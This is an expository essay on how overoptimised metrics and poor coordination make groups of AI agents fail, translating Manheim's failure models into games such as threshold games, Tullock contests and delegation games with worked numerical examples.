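In practice nobody knows how heavy the tail is. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that if developers can't write down the true goal, they can't measure how far the metric departs from it either. They conclude that strong failure is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that developers need a limit on optimisation. Their point about measurement is convincing, but the conclusion is less well supported. They acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions, and not knowing the tail is no evidence that it is heavy. They also argue that a discrepancy can grow in any of the many respects that a metric leaves out, which makes heavy tails more likely but doesn't establish how much more likely.

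Manheim similarly argues that these failures are inevitable because no model of a complex system can be complete. An incomplete model guarantees some error, but the normal case shows that an error can persist under any amount of optimisation without ever making the goal worse.

The agent's capability also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. It also shows that, however little information is available, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently limited agent improves on present performance. Keeping each agent weak may not be enough in a system with several agents, because their combined effect can still be strong.

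### Several agents and one threshold

In Manheim's model 1.1, group overoptimisation, several agents increase the same quantity, which helps their goals up to a point $a$ and harms them beyond it. No agent can reach $a$ alone, but together they can pass it.

The printed formula defines each agent's metric partly in terms of that same metric, so we can't use it to calculate the metric. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, and if we rearrange the formula to give the goal instead, we get

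$$G_i = \begin{cases} M_i & \text{if } M_i \le a \\ a - M_i & \text{if } M_i > a \end{cases}$$

Suppose three marketing agents at one company can each send a customer up to 40 messages a year, and customers lose patience after 100. If two agents send the maximum, the metric and the goal are both 80. If the third does too, the metric rises to 120 but the goal drops to −20. Testing any one or two of the agents would not have revealed the problem.

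Manheim adds that uncoordinated agents will probably look for factors that nobody else is manipulating yet, since those are easier and more rewarding to exploit. The combined effect is then harder to notice, because each agent is changing something different. One of the paper's examples is academics who keep finding new ways to weaken statistical standards.

Model 1.2, catastrophic threshold failure, takes this further. Each agent controls and sees only its own number $x_i$, but the goal depends on the total:

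$$M_i = x_i, \qquad G_i = \begin{cases} a + \sum x_i & \text{if } \sum x_i \le T \\ a - \sum x_i & \text{if } \sum x_i > T \end{cases}$$

In Manheim's example of overfishing, each group sees only its local fish, and the whole population collapses when the combined catch is too large. In another example, two pricing bots on Amazon drove a biology book's price into the tens of millions of dollars.

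Let three agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 4, with $T = 10$ and $a = 5$. Each maximises its own number and picks 4:

| Total | Every agent's goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 14 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 11 | −6 |
| 12 | −7 |

The total is 12, so every goal scores −7, whereas a total of 10 would have scored 15. Only 4 of the 125 possible combinations of choices exceed the threshold, and the agents pick the worst of them. If they had chosen at random, every goal would have scored about 10.3 on average.

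Manheim attributes the failure to what the agents can't see, because they are collaborating but none of them knows the total. Going by the formula, however, most of the loss in this example comes from the metric. An agent that maximises $x_i$ would choose 4 even if it could see everybody's number, so better visibility alone would change nothing. If the agents instead pursued the goal, and knew the threshold and that there were three of them, they could each choose 3 and score 14 without seeing each other's numbers or communicating.

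A natural remedy is to make each agent optimise less. Manheim discusses quantilisers, which pick at random from the best few options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose each of the three agents picks at random from 2, 3 and 4. The total then exceeds the threshold in 4 cases out of 27, and the average goal is about 10.7 instead of −7. But if a fourth agent of the same kind joins, the total exceeds the threshold in 66 cases out of 81. This fits Manheim's assessment that such limits can help prevent accidental overoptimisation but are not an effective defence against systemic failures that arise from interaction. The right amount of restraint depends on the number of other agents, which isn't part of an agent's own goal or metric.

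### Competing for the same resource

In models 2.1 and 2.2, the agents waste money competing with each other. They bid for shares of a fixed resource, and each agent's share is its bid divided by the total of all bids. They then spend the rest of their money using their shares. The goal depends on what all the agents produce together, so money spent on bidding does not contribute to it.

Manheim's formulas for these models contain a goal but no metric. To explain why an agent would bid too much, we have to supply a metric, and the obvious choice is the agent's own output. Suppose two research groups have 10 each to spend, and a group's output is its share of the laboratory times the money it has left. If both bid 1, each has half the laboratory and 9 left, so each produces 4.5 and the total is 9. If one group raises its bid to 3, its output rises to 5.25, but the other's falls to 2.25 and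 the total falls to 7.5. If the other group then bids 3 too, the shares are equal again and the total falls to 7.

Manheim's real-world example is scientists who spend time on grant applications instead of research. The paper claims that this sometimes causes a net loss. Differences in ability can make things worse, because a less capable agent may win a resource and then use it badly, which harms its own goal too.

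In model 2.1 (unintended resource contention), agents may prefer different uses of the resource. In model 2.2 (unnecessary resource contention), they all have the same reward function but still overspend because they don't coordinate. Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents have identical preferences and can communicate, one can simply announce what it will do and the rest can follow. No agent has a reason to lie, so model 2.2 should mostly be a problem where messages are too slow, use too many resources or aren't private enough.

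That only holds if the agents pursue the shared reward. If each maximises its own output, an announcement of low bids gives the others a reason to bid higher. The two models therefore need different remedies depending on a metric that Manheim's formulas leave out.

### Is the list complete?

Manheim calls the list of failure modes "conceptually complete" but names three limits. The first is its focus on two parties or on groups of individually harmless agents, which leaves out collusion and indirect manipulation.

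Second, the list leaves out other factors that make metric failures worse. Manheim's example is a program that predicts more crime in areas with many minority residents. Police then patrol those areas more and find more crime there, and the program learns from the new figures. The original error may be small, but the figures appear to confirm it because the program's predictions helped to create them.

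The third is that the list covers only failures that directly involve overoptimising a metric. It excludes agents that learn a prejudice from their training data and agents that nobody asked to be fair.

With these limits, the claim is that any overoptimisation failure among a few agents falls into one of five classes. Manheim doesn't prove even this, and allows that interactions among more agents may need more specific classes.

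Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors and find that overoptimisation doesn't neatly capture all of them. Some fit fairly well. Security threats resemble the adversarial models, and information asymmetry is close to model 1.2, in which agents lack information about each other. Emergent agency, in which a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has, is harder to fit because a model that lists a goal and a metric for each agent has no entry for the group.

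Problems of commitment and trust are the clearest misfit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect even if each has a perfect metric, with $M_i = G_i$, so improving the metrics can't help. Each player lacks a way to make a promise that the other can rely on. Manheim's second heading, coordination failure, is broad enough to include this case, since it covers agents that clash despite potentially compatible goals. But then the list includes a failure that doesn't involve overoptimising an imperfect metric.

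### What poker adds

Manheim's paper begins its discussion of multi-agent systems with poker, which shows what the later formulas leave out. In Texas Hold'em, each player has two hidden cards and shares five open ones with the others. Without betting, a player would only need to know the probability of holding the best hand. With two players, there are about $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ different deals. Adding betting, limited to three rounds per stage, raises the number of situations to around $10^{18}$, several hundred thousand times as many.

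Bets add a difficulty beyond the number of situations. A bet reveals something about the hidden cards, so each player has to revise its estimate of the other's hand after every bet. Because both players know this, a player can also bet to mislead the other. It may bluff with a weak hand, or bet low with a strong one to draw more money into the pot.

Suppose the pot holds 100 and the other player bets 100. You can pay 100 to call and see their cards, and your hand beats a bluff but nothing else. If the other player bluffs half the time, calling earns you 50 on average. If they bluff one time in five, it loses you 40 on average. Your cards, the pot and the bet are the same in both cases, so the right choice depends on how often you expect the other player to bluff. How often they should bluff depends on how often they expect you to call.

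None of Manheim's toy models include such expectations. In them, agents optimise without coordinating and without prior knowledge of each other. Manheim attributes all the failures in the paper to agents' models that don't fully account for other agents' behaviour, and notes that designers often treat that behaviour as noise. But $G_i$ and $M_i$ only record what agent $i$ is supposed to want and what it maximises. They can show that an agent ignored the others, but not what it should have expected from them.

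The same gap appears in practical guidance. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists "deficient theory of mind", a poor grasp of what others know or intend, as one of six failure modes for teams of language-model agents. This failure mode applies to every type of team the guide covers except those equivalent to a single agent.

In model 1.2, the three agents could have scored 14 by each choosing 3, but whether 3 is a good choice depends on what the others choose. If the other two each choose 4, an agent that chooses 3 brings the total to 11 and every goal scores −6, so it should choose 2 instead. To work out what an agent should choose, we need to say what it expects the others to do, and what they expect it to do.

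## What changes when the same failures are written as games?

A game specification includes what each agent expects the others to do. Manheim doesn't write any of the failures in the paper as games, so the three translations below are new, although one uses a contest that economists have long studied.

### From a description to a game

Turning a description into a game takes six steps:

1. List the players, meaning everyone whose choices affect the outcome. If luck matters, add chance as an extra player with fixed probabilities.
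2. List the actions open to each player.
3. Decide who moves when.
4. Say what each player knows at each of its moves.
5. Give each player a payoff for every outcome.
6. Choose a solution concept, which is a rule that says which outcomes to expect. Nash equilibrium is the usual choice.

Manheim's model of a shared threshold covers only part of this:

| Step | What the model gives | What we have to add |
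|---|---|---|
| Players | Several agents | How many there are |
| Actions | Each agent sets its own number | Which numbers it can choose |
| Order of moves | Nothing | Everyone moves at once |
| Information | Nobody sees the others' numbers | Whether they know the threshold |
| Payoffs | A metric and a goal | Which of the two the agents pursue |
| Solution concept | Nothing | Nash equilibrium |

Game theorists often draw the result as a tree. Each branching point belongs to a player or to chance, and each end point has a payoff for every player. An information set groups the points that a player can't tell apart when it has to choose. Information sets can also represent simultaneous moves. We let one player go first and put all of the second player's points into one information set, because the second player can't see the first move.

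One verbal description can fit a whole family of games, sometimes an infinite one, as Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) point out in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*. They built a system in which a language model writes the game tree, and found that hidden information was the hardest part. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could use error messages to correct its code, but in five attempts per game it produced a correct tree for only 2 of 11 games with hidden information. When it was first prompted to work out what each player knew, it succeeded at least once on all 11 games, but on all five attempts for only 4. The largest game had 25 decision points, and the researchers checked the trees by hand.

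A translation can also be well formed but wrong. In *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models*, Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024) had GPT-4o translate game descriptions into logic, and rated 98% of the results correct in form but only 88% correct in meaning. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but they still can't recover a payoff or an order of moves that is missing from the description.

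### One collapse, three games

In the threshold example, three agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 4. Every agent's goal is 5 plus the total if the total is at most 10, and 5 minus the total if it is higher.

If the payoffs are the metrics, each agent wants its own number to be high. Choosing 4 is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. The only equilibrium is 4, 4, 4, which gives a total of 12 and a goal value of −7. But judged by the payoffs, nothing has gone wrong. Each agent gets 4, the most it could get, so the outcome is on the Pareto frontier. Even when we write the failure as a game, we still need the metrics to predict what the agents will do and the goals to see that it is a failure.

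In the game version, the payoffs are the agents' goals, and everyone knows the rules. The best total is 10, which three agents can reach in six ways. Either one agent chooses 2 and the others choose 4, or one chooses 4 and the others choose 3, and any of the three can be the one that differs. All six are equilibria, because an agent that raises its number pushes the total over the threshold and one that lowers it loses points. They are the only equilibria in which the agents don't randomise. The cautious plan of 3, 3, 3 isn't an equilibrium, because an agent that expects the others to follow it does better by choosing 4. If all three reason like this, the total is 12 again.

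So agents with the right goal and full knowledge of the rules can still fail, because they don't know which equilibrium the others have in mind. If each agent picks one of the six perfect plans at random and does its own part of it, the total exceeds 10 in 37.5% of cases and the goal averages 6.5. That is worse than the 10.3 they would average by choosing their numbers at random.

A convention that one particular agent always chooses 2 would solve this, and no agent would have a reason to break it. Agents that cannot assign roles can randomise instead. If each chooses 3 about 97.7% of the time and 4 otherwise, no agent can gain by changing its own odds, and the average goal is 14.03.

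The agents may also not know where the threshold is. The game then has incomplete information, meaning that players don't know some fact about the game itself, such as a payoff or another player's objective. The standard way to model this, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced, is to add a chance move at the start that settles the unknown fact. The players know the probabilities but don't see the result.

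Suppose the threshold is really 10, but the agents' evidence makes it 95% likely to be 12 and 5% likely to be 10. A total of 12 then gives an expected goal of 15.8, while a total of 10 guarantees 15. The best plan is therefore for all three agents to choose 4, which is also an equilibrium, but they are unlucky and overshoot the threshold. But not knowing the threshold doesn't always lead to overshooting. If 8, 10 and 12 were equally likely, the best plan would be to stop at 8, which guarantees a goal of 13.

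The same three choices and the same collapse can therefore have three different causes:

| Why all three chose 4 | What would prevent it |
|---|---|
| Each was maximising its own number | A different metric |
| Each expected another agent to hold back | A convention, or a message about who will choose 2 |
| The threshold was probably 12 | Better information about the threshold |

Applying the wrong remedy may achieve nothing. For example, a convention about who chooses 2 won't stop agents from all choosing 4 if they think the threshold is probably 12, since they all expect to do better that way.

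### When holding back costs money

In these games with shared goals, an agent gains nothing by leaving the effort to others, but it can gain when the players pay individually. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) divided 240 people into groups of six and gave each person 40 dollars. Over ten rounds, they could pay into a common fund to prevent a catastrophe. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone lost 90% of the money they had left.

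The researchers told some groups that the threshold was 120 dollars, and 90% of these groups reached it. They told other groups only that it would be a random amount between 0 and 240 dollars, and just 30% of those groups contributed at least 120 dollars.

The payoffs show why. With a known threshold, one player's contribution can be decisive. If the other five have paid in 100 dollars, a player who adds 20 keeps the remaining 20, while one who adds nothing keeps only 4. With the random threshold, suppose everyone has paid in 10 dollars. One more dollar raises the chance of success by 1/240. That is worth about 11 cents to the player who pays it and 67 cents to the group, but it costs the player the 32 cents they would have kept of it on average. Each player therefore does better by not paying, although the group would do better if everybody paid. As *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and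 framing climate change* puts it, the uncertainty turns a coordination game back into a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players.

A little uncertainty about a threshold may be enough to make groups fail. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which groups had to buy enough tokens to reach a threshold. When the threshold was known to be 150, 80% of the groups succeeded. When it could be anywhere from 145 to 155, 40% did, and when it could be anywhere from 140 to 160, none did. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, people in experiments where they take from a resource also take too much when they don't know the limit.

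### Bidding for a resource

In Manheim's models of resource contention, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. If each agent cares only about its own share and keeps whatever it doesn't bid, this is a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives lobbying, lawsuits and competitions for grants as examples of contests. With $n$ bidders, a prize worth $V$, and $b_i$ for agent $i$'s bid, the payoff is

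$$\Pi_i = \frac{b_i}{B}\,V - b_i, \qquad B = \sum_j b_j$$

An agent should raise its bid as long as the extra share is worth more than it costs. Differentiating the payoff shows that it should stop where

$$\frac{B - b_i}{B^2}\,V = 1$$

Corchón proves that there is only one equilibrium and that all the bids in it are equal. We can therefore set $B = nb$, which gives

$$b = \frac{n-1}{n^2}\,V, \qquad nb = \frac{n-1}{n}\,V$$

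For a prize worth 100:

| Bidders | Each bids | All bids together | Each has left after bidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Suppose two agents bid for a prize of 100, which is split in proportion to their bids. If both bid 1, each has 49 left after subtracting its bid. But either of them could then bid 9 instead, take 90% of the prize and have 81 left. Neither can gain by changing its bid once both bid 25. They still split the prize equally at that point, but each has only 25 left.

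Whether this spending is wasted depends on where it goes. If the owner of the resource collects the bids, the money has only changed hands. Corchón notes that someone concerned with social welfare would stop contests that produce nothing, such as a fight over a monopoly, but might subsidise contests that produce research.

Small changes to the specification can have large effects. According to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), letting two bidders move one after the other makes no difference, but a sequential contest with only a few more players can use up almost the whole prize. The outcome also depends on how strongly the shares respond to the bids. In the formula above, doubling a bid doubles its weight. If doubling a bid quadrupled its weight instead, a result in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) implies that even two bidders would spend the entire prize between them.

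How much of the prize the bids use up also depends on the solution concept. In the basic contest, where doubling a bid doubles its weight, the bids in the Nash equilibrium never use up the whole prize, however many bidders there are. But Leininger points out in *Is it really Overdissipation* that bids in the same contest can use up the whole prize under a different solution concept. For example, if developers keep whichever bidding agent does better than its rivals, each of the $n$ agents bids $V/n$, which uses up the whole prize $V$. Two agents competing for a prize of 100 would each bid 50, instead of the 25 they would bid in the Nash equilibrium.

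Manheim's own version is milder, because an agent needs its remaining money to make use of its share. The two research groups from the earlier example have 10 each to spend. In equilibrium, each bids 3.33, and together they produce 6.67 instead of almost 10. No group bids more than half its money, however many compete.

### Can agents with the same goal waste money on bidding?

Manheim's claim that agents with the same preferences still overspend on bidding needs a further assumption. If every agent's payoff is the value of the resource minus everybody's bids, a higher bid makes every agent worse off, including the bidder, so the lowest possible bid is the dominant strategy.

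If the agents instead pursue private metrics, such as their own output, they will overbid as before. But bids can also be wasted when agents pursue the shared goal and disagree about how to reach it. Suppose two agents both want the most useful research, and each believes that the resource is worth 100 in its own project and 60 in the other's. Each therefore estimates that winning the whole resource, rather than losing it to the other, would add 40 to the shared goal. This makes it a Tullock contest over a prize of 40, so each bids 10. If the two projects are in fact equally good, the 20 they spend achieves nothing.

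Agents can also duplicate each other's efforts. If an outsider will take the resource unless an agent pays 10 to secure it, two agents that can't communicate may both pay.

Mistaken beliefs have less predictable effects when the prizes are private. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) examines players who overestimate how much their own effort affects the result. More overconfidence raises spending when overconfidence is low relative to the number of players, but lowers it when overconfidence is already high. In the first case, it can make the players spend more than the prize is worth.

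### A victim that expects noise

In goal poisoning, the opponent adds errors to the victim's readings and the victim picks the highest one. To turn this into a game, we have to let the victim choose how to use the readings, and we have to specify what it knows about the errors.

Suppose the victim knows how large the error tends to be for each option. If the true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best estimate of an option's true value is its reading divided by $1+\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error. If $\sigma$ is 3 for all ten options, the victim divides every reading by 10. This makes its estimates more accurate but doesn't change their order, so it picks the same option as before, which is worth 0.49 on average.

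Anticipating the noise helps only if the victim can do something else, such as decline or buy a better sensor. Suppose it can turn down all ten options and take something worth exactly 1. A naive victim sees a top reading of about 4.87 and accepts. A victim that corrects for the noise estimates that option's value at about 0.49 and nearly always declines. If the victim can buy a better sensor, reducing $\sigma$ from 3 to 1 would raise the average value of its pick from 0.49 to 1.09, so it should pay up to 0.60 for the improvement.

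If the errors differ in size, the victim can re-rank the options. An option measured at 3 with $\sigma = 2$ has an estimated value of 0.6, while one measured at 2 with $\sigma = 0.5$ has an estimated value of 1.6, so the naive victim would wrongly choose the first.

This estimate becomes unreliable if the opponent knows the true values and uses them to decide where to put the noise, because the placement of the noise then reveals something about the values. If the opponent always adds noise to the five worst options, a naive victim averages −0.67. A victim that knows this can ignore the noisy options and always get the best of the ten, worth 1.54 on average. But an opponent that expects this would start adding noise to good options too.

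We can still work out the result of best play on both sides if the opponent can add unlimited noise without penalty and the victim has to pick something. The victim can average 0 whatever the opponent does, by ignoring the readings and picking at random. It can't do better than that if the opponent adds enough noise to make all ten readings useless. The victim therefore averages 0, which is better than −0.67 but much worse than the 1.54 it would get from accurate readings.

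### What the extra detail costs

The most obvious drawback is that we need to know the payoffs, often as exact numbers and not just as a ranking. In the game where the threshold was probably 12, exceeding it gave a goal of −7, and the agents were right to take the risk. If exceeding it had given anything worse than −23, they should have stopped at 10, even though the ranking of the outcomes would be the same. Modellers can sometimes estimate payoffs from behaviour, but different payoffs may explain the same behaviour equally well, as with the three agents that all chose 4.

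A game may also have too many equilibria to give a useful prediction. Increasing the number of agents from three to six and the threshold from 10 to 20 raises the number of equilibria in which no agent randomises from 6 to 126. Hurlstone and colleagues found their ten-round game too complex to analyse fully, so they treated it as if the players moved only once and were indifferent to risk. Even then, the game with the known threshold had one equilibrium in which the group pays 120 dollars and another in which nobody pays.

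Equilibrium predictions also assume that the players reason in a particular way, and in the same experiment their accuracy varied widely between conditions. Groups facing the widest uncertainty contributed a total of 101 dollars, about nine times the equilibrium of about 11 and close to the 107 that would have been best for the group. Other groups, which learned halfway through that the threshold was between 108 and 132 dollars, contributed 124 on average, almost exactly the equilibrium of 125.

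Level-k reasoning is an alternative to Nash equilibrium in which players think only a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, a level-1 player assumes the others are at level 0, a level-2 player assumes they are at level 1, and so on. In the threshold game with goals as payoffs, suppose level-0 agents choose at random. A level-1 agent's best choice is then 3, a level-2 agent's is 4, and a level-3 agent's is 2. Three agents at level 1 reach a total of 9 and score 14. Three agents at level 2 reach 12 and score −7, so an extra step of reasoning by everyone causes the collapse.

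*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes language-model agents as players of this kind. That description may assume too much consistency, because *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (2026) reports gaps between what language models observe, what they believe about their opponents and what they do. It also reports that the letter used to label an action can affect whether a model picks its best response, even though the label has nothing to do with strategy.

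Modellers make mistakes too. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects the first release of its own benchmark, a collection of 1,855 games played by language models. One error was that the benchmark had used a wrong equilibrium as the target for the models' play.

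## How can a game separate badly aligned agents from agents that cooperate badly?

An ordinary game has only one set of payoffs, so it can represent either the agents' metrics, which we need to predict what they do, or their goals, which we need to judge whether the result is a failure. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) represents both with a delegation game, which is a pair of games with the same actions. We predict what the agents will do from the agent game, which contains their own payoffs, and judge the result by the principal game, which contains the payoffs of the people they act for.

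The main quantity of interest is the principals' welfare regret, which is the best average payoff they could have had minus the one they get. The agents' welfare regret is calculated the same way from their own payoffs. When the three agents in the threshold example all choose 4 to maximise their own numbers, their regret is 0, but their principals' regret is 22, because the principals could have averaged 15 and got −7. If the agents share their principals' goals but each expects another to hold back, both regrets are 22. The actions and the damage are the same in both cases, but we can tell from the agents' regret whether they had the wrong objective or failed to coordinate.

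### Two cars and two passengers

In the main example of Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway (A) and a beachfront road (B). The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront road 2. If both cars choose the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. Their passengers have different tastes:

| Car 1, car 2 | Cars' payoffs | Cars' average | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' average |
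|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

The motorway is a dominant strategy for both cars. If the other car is on the motorway, joining it gives 3 and the beachfront gives 2. If the other car is on the beachfront, the motorway gives 6 and the beachfront gives 0. In the only equilibrium, therefore, both cars take the motorway and average 3, although they would average 4 on different roads. Sourbut and colleagues also define an ideal welfare, the average payoff if every player could have its favourite outcome at once. For the cars this is 6, but they can't reach it because only one of them can have the motorway to itself.

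The price of anarchy compares the best achievable welfare with the welfare in the worst equilibrium, usually as a ratio. For the cars it is 4/3, but it can be much higher. In the basic Tullock contest, if the bids are wasted, it equals the number of bidders. For example, ten bidders could keep almost the whole prize between them by bidding very little, but in equilibrium they keep only a tenth of it. A drawback of the ratio is that it depends on where we set zero on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to all the cars' payoffs would lower it from 1.33 to 1.08 without changing anyone's choices. Sourbut and colleagues instead use the difference, which would stay at 1.

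The price of anarchy in the cars' game doesn't measure how well the passengers do. When the cars take different roads, the outcome is equally good for them whichever one gets the motorway, but the passengers average 3 if car 1 gets it and 5 if car 2 does. So if car 1 gets it, the cars have cooperated perfectly, but the passengers average 2 less than they could have.

We can also use the two games to compare remedies. Giving each car its passenger's payoffs fixes alignment, and getting the cars to maximise their joint payoff fixes cooperation. The passengers then average:

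| | Each car acts for itself | Cars maximise their joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Cars keep their own payoffs** | 2.5 | 3 or 5 |
| **Cars get their passengers' payoffs** | 3 or 5 | 5 |

With the passengers' payoffs, both ways of taking different roads are equilibria. In the worse one, a car that switched alone would neither gain nor lose. So in this game, either remedy alone guarantees the passengers an average of only 3, and they need both remedies to be sure of 5.

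### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish control of an agent by its principal from cooperation between agents. They split each into alignment (what the agents want) and capability (how well they get it), which gives four measures, each from 0 to 1.

Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. Because the same preferences can be written with different numbers, we first have to put both on a common scale. Let $u_i$ be the list of agent $i$'s payoffs over all outcomes. We subtract a constant $c_i$ and divide by the size of what remains:

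$$v_i = \frac{u_i - c_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \lVert u_i - c_i \rVert$$

With hats for the principal's versions, individual alignment is

$$IA_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{v}_i - v_i \rVert$$

Identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones score 0. In the worked example, $c_i$ is the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoff, and the size of a list is the largest absolute value in it. Car 1's payoffs, in the order of the table, become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap between corresponding entries is 4/3, so car 1's alignment is 1/3. Car 2's alignment is 5/6.

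Individual capability is the share of the available range that an agent obtains, given what the others do:

$$IC_i = \frac{u_i - u_i^{\min}}{u_i^{\max} - u_i^{\min}}$$

If car 2 is on the motorway, car 1 can get anything from 2 to 3. If it picks the motorway 90% of the time, it averages 2.9 and has a capability of 0.9.

Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about everybody's total payoff. Agents with stronger preferences, meaning a larger $m_i$, count for more:

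$$CA = 1 - \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\lVert v_W - v_i \rVert, \qquad v_W = \frac{\sum_i m_i v_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

For the cars this is 1/3. Both want to avoid sharing the beachfront, but they disagree about who should have the motorway.

Collective capability measures how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents are sure to close. Agents with collective capability $CC$ reach an average payoff of at least

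$$w_\epsilon + CC\,(w_\star - w_0)$$

where $w_\star$ is the best achievable average, $w_0$ is the average in the worst equilibrium, and $w_\epsilon$ is the worst average that the agents' individual errors allow. Cars that never make errors have $w_\epsilon = w_0 = 3$, so they are sure of 3 with a collective capability of 0, 3.5 with 0.5, and 4 with 1. It doesn't matter whether they get there by talking, making binding promises or following a rule.

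Sourbut and colleagues prove that we can fix any three of the measures and still find a game in which the remaining one takes any value we choose. This is possible because alignment depends on the payoffs, while capability depends on how the agents play. The alignment measures count preferences over every outcome, including those that will never occur, because if they counted only the equilibria, a change in an agent's capability could change its measured alignment.

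When car 1 takes the beachfront so that car 2 can have the motorway, car 1 gets 2 instead of the 3 it could have had, so its capability under the formula is 0. An observer who saw only this trip couldn't tell whether car 1 was being considerate or had chosen badly. To tell the difference, we need to know how each car acts on its own as well as how the cars act together.

### How capable, aligned agents can still fail

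Principals can do badly even with perfect control of every agent. Sourbut and colleagues show this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and always makes its best response. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 0.99 and mutual defection gives each 0.01, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, which leaves each principal 0.98 worse off than under mutual cooperation, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. With more extreme payoffs, this loss can get arbitrarily close to 1.

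Agents can cooperate badly even when their preferences are nearly identical. Sourbut and colleagues use the Traveller's Dilemma to show this. In one common version, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. The players' payoffs never differ by more than 4, and their collective alignment is about 0.92 with the scaling used in the paper's experiments. But each player does better by naming one less than the other, until both name 2. They then get 2 each, when they could have had 100 each.

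Small individual errors can be just as damaging, even in a game whose only equilibrium is ideal for everybody. The proof by Sourbut and colleagues relies on a game that works roughly like this one, which shows a player's own payoff:

| Own choice | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is always the best choice, and two perfect players get 100 each. If both choose B, each gets 0.9, when choosing A would have given it 1. Each therefore has an individual capability of 0.9, although together they have lost over 99% of the payoff they could have had. Neither looks very incompetent, because the other's mistake leaves it with little to gain.

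Some games are less fragile. Sourbut and colleagues show that if every near-equilibrium is close to a true equilibrium, the loss is at most proportional to that distance. A few errors can even help the two cars and their passengers. If car 1 takes the beachfront by mistake 10% of the time while car 2 stays on the motorway, the cars' average rises from 3 to 3.1 and the passengers' from 2.5 to 2.75.

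Agents that are perfectly aligned with their principals and perfectly capable, both individually and together, are certain to reach the principals' Pareto frontier, but they may miss the point on it with the highest average payoff. This is because the agents maximise their total payoff, which depends on each agent's scale. Suppose we multiply payoffs by 100 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as we did earlier for Row, but this time only for Row's agent. The agent's preferences are still exactly Row's, so its alignment is 1. But the agents now maximise their total by having Row defect and Column cooperate, which gives the principals 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

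Ruling this out requires the ratio $r_i = \hat{m}_i / m_i$, which converts an agent's payoffs into its principal's units, to be the same for every agent-principal pair. Sourbut and colleagues call this condition calibration. Calibration is partly about fairness, since the agents' scales determine whose interests prevail when they can't satisfy everyone. An assistant that treats each of its user's wishes as an emergency would get that user more than a fair share.

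### How much can the principals lose?

The main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' regret:

$$\hat{w}_\star - \hat{w} \le \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat{m}_i(1 - IA_i) + r^*\big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1 - CC)(w_\star - w_0)\big] + R$$

The proof starts from the principals' regret and replaces each principal's payoffs with those of its agent, adding an allowance for how much the two can differ. This leaves the agents' own regret, which comes from individual errors and from failing to cooperate. The proof converts that regret into the principals' units using a single rate $r^*$, which lies between the smallest and largest $r_i$, and $R$ corrects for using one rate for everybody. The constant $K$ converts a distance between whole lists of payoffs into a limit on the difference at any one outcome.

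For two cars that make no individual errors and don't cooperate, the worked example's scaling gives $K = 1$, $r_1 = 1/3$ and $r_2 = 1$. With $r^* = 2/3$, the terms are:

| Term | Source of loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat{m}_i(1 - IA_i)$ | Cars want something different from their passengers | 2.33 |
| $r^*(w_0 - w_\epsilon)$ | Individual errors | 0 |
| $r^*(1 - CC)(w_\star - w_0)$ | Failure to cooperate | 0.67 |
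| $R$ | Unequal conversion rates | 0.67 |

The limit is therefore 3.67. The passengers' actual regret is 2.5, so the theorem holds, but the limit is not useful here because even the passengers' worst outcome has a regret of only 3.5. The misalignment term is large because it allows for the greatest possible disagreement at both outcomes being compared, and for both passengers at once.

The terms also don't measure how much each kind of failure contributes to the actual loss. Misalignment accounts for 2.33 of the limit, but fixing it alone could remove all 2.5 of the regret or only 0.5, depending on which equilibrium the cars then reach.

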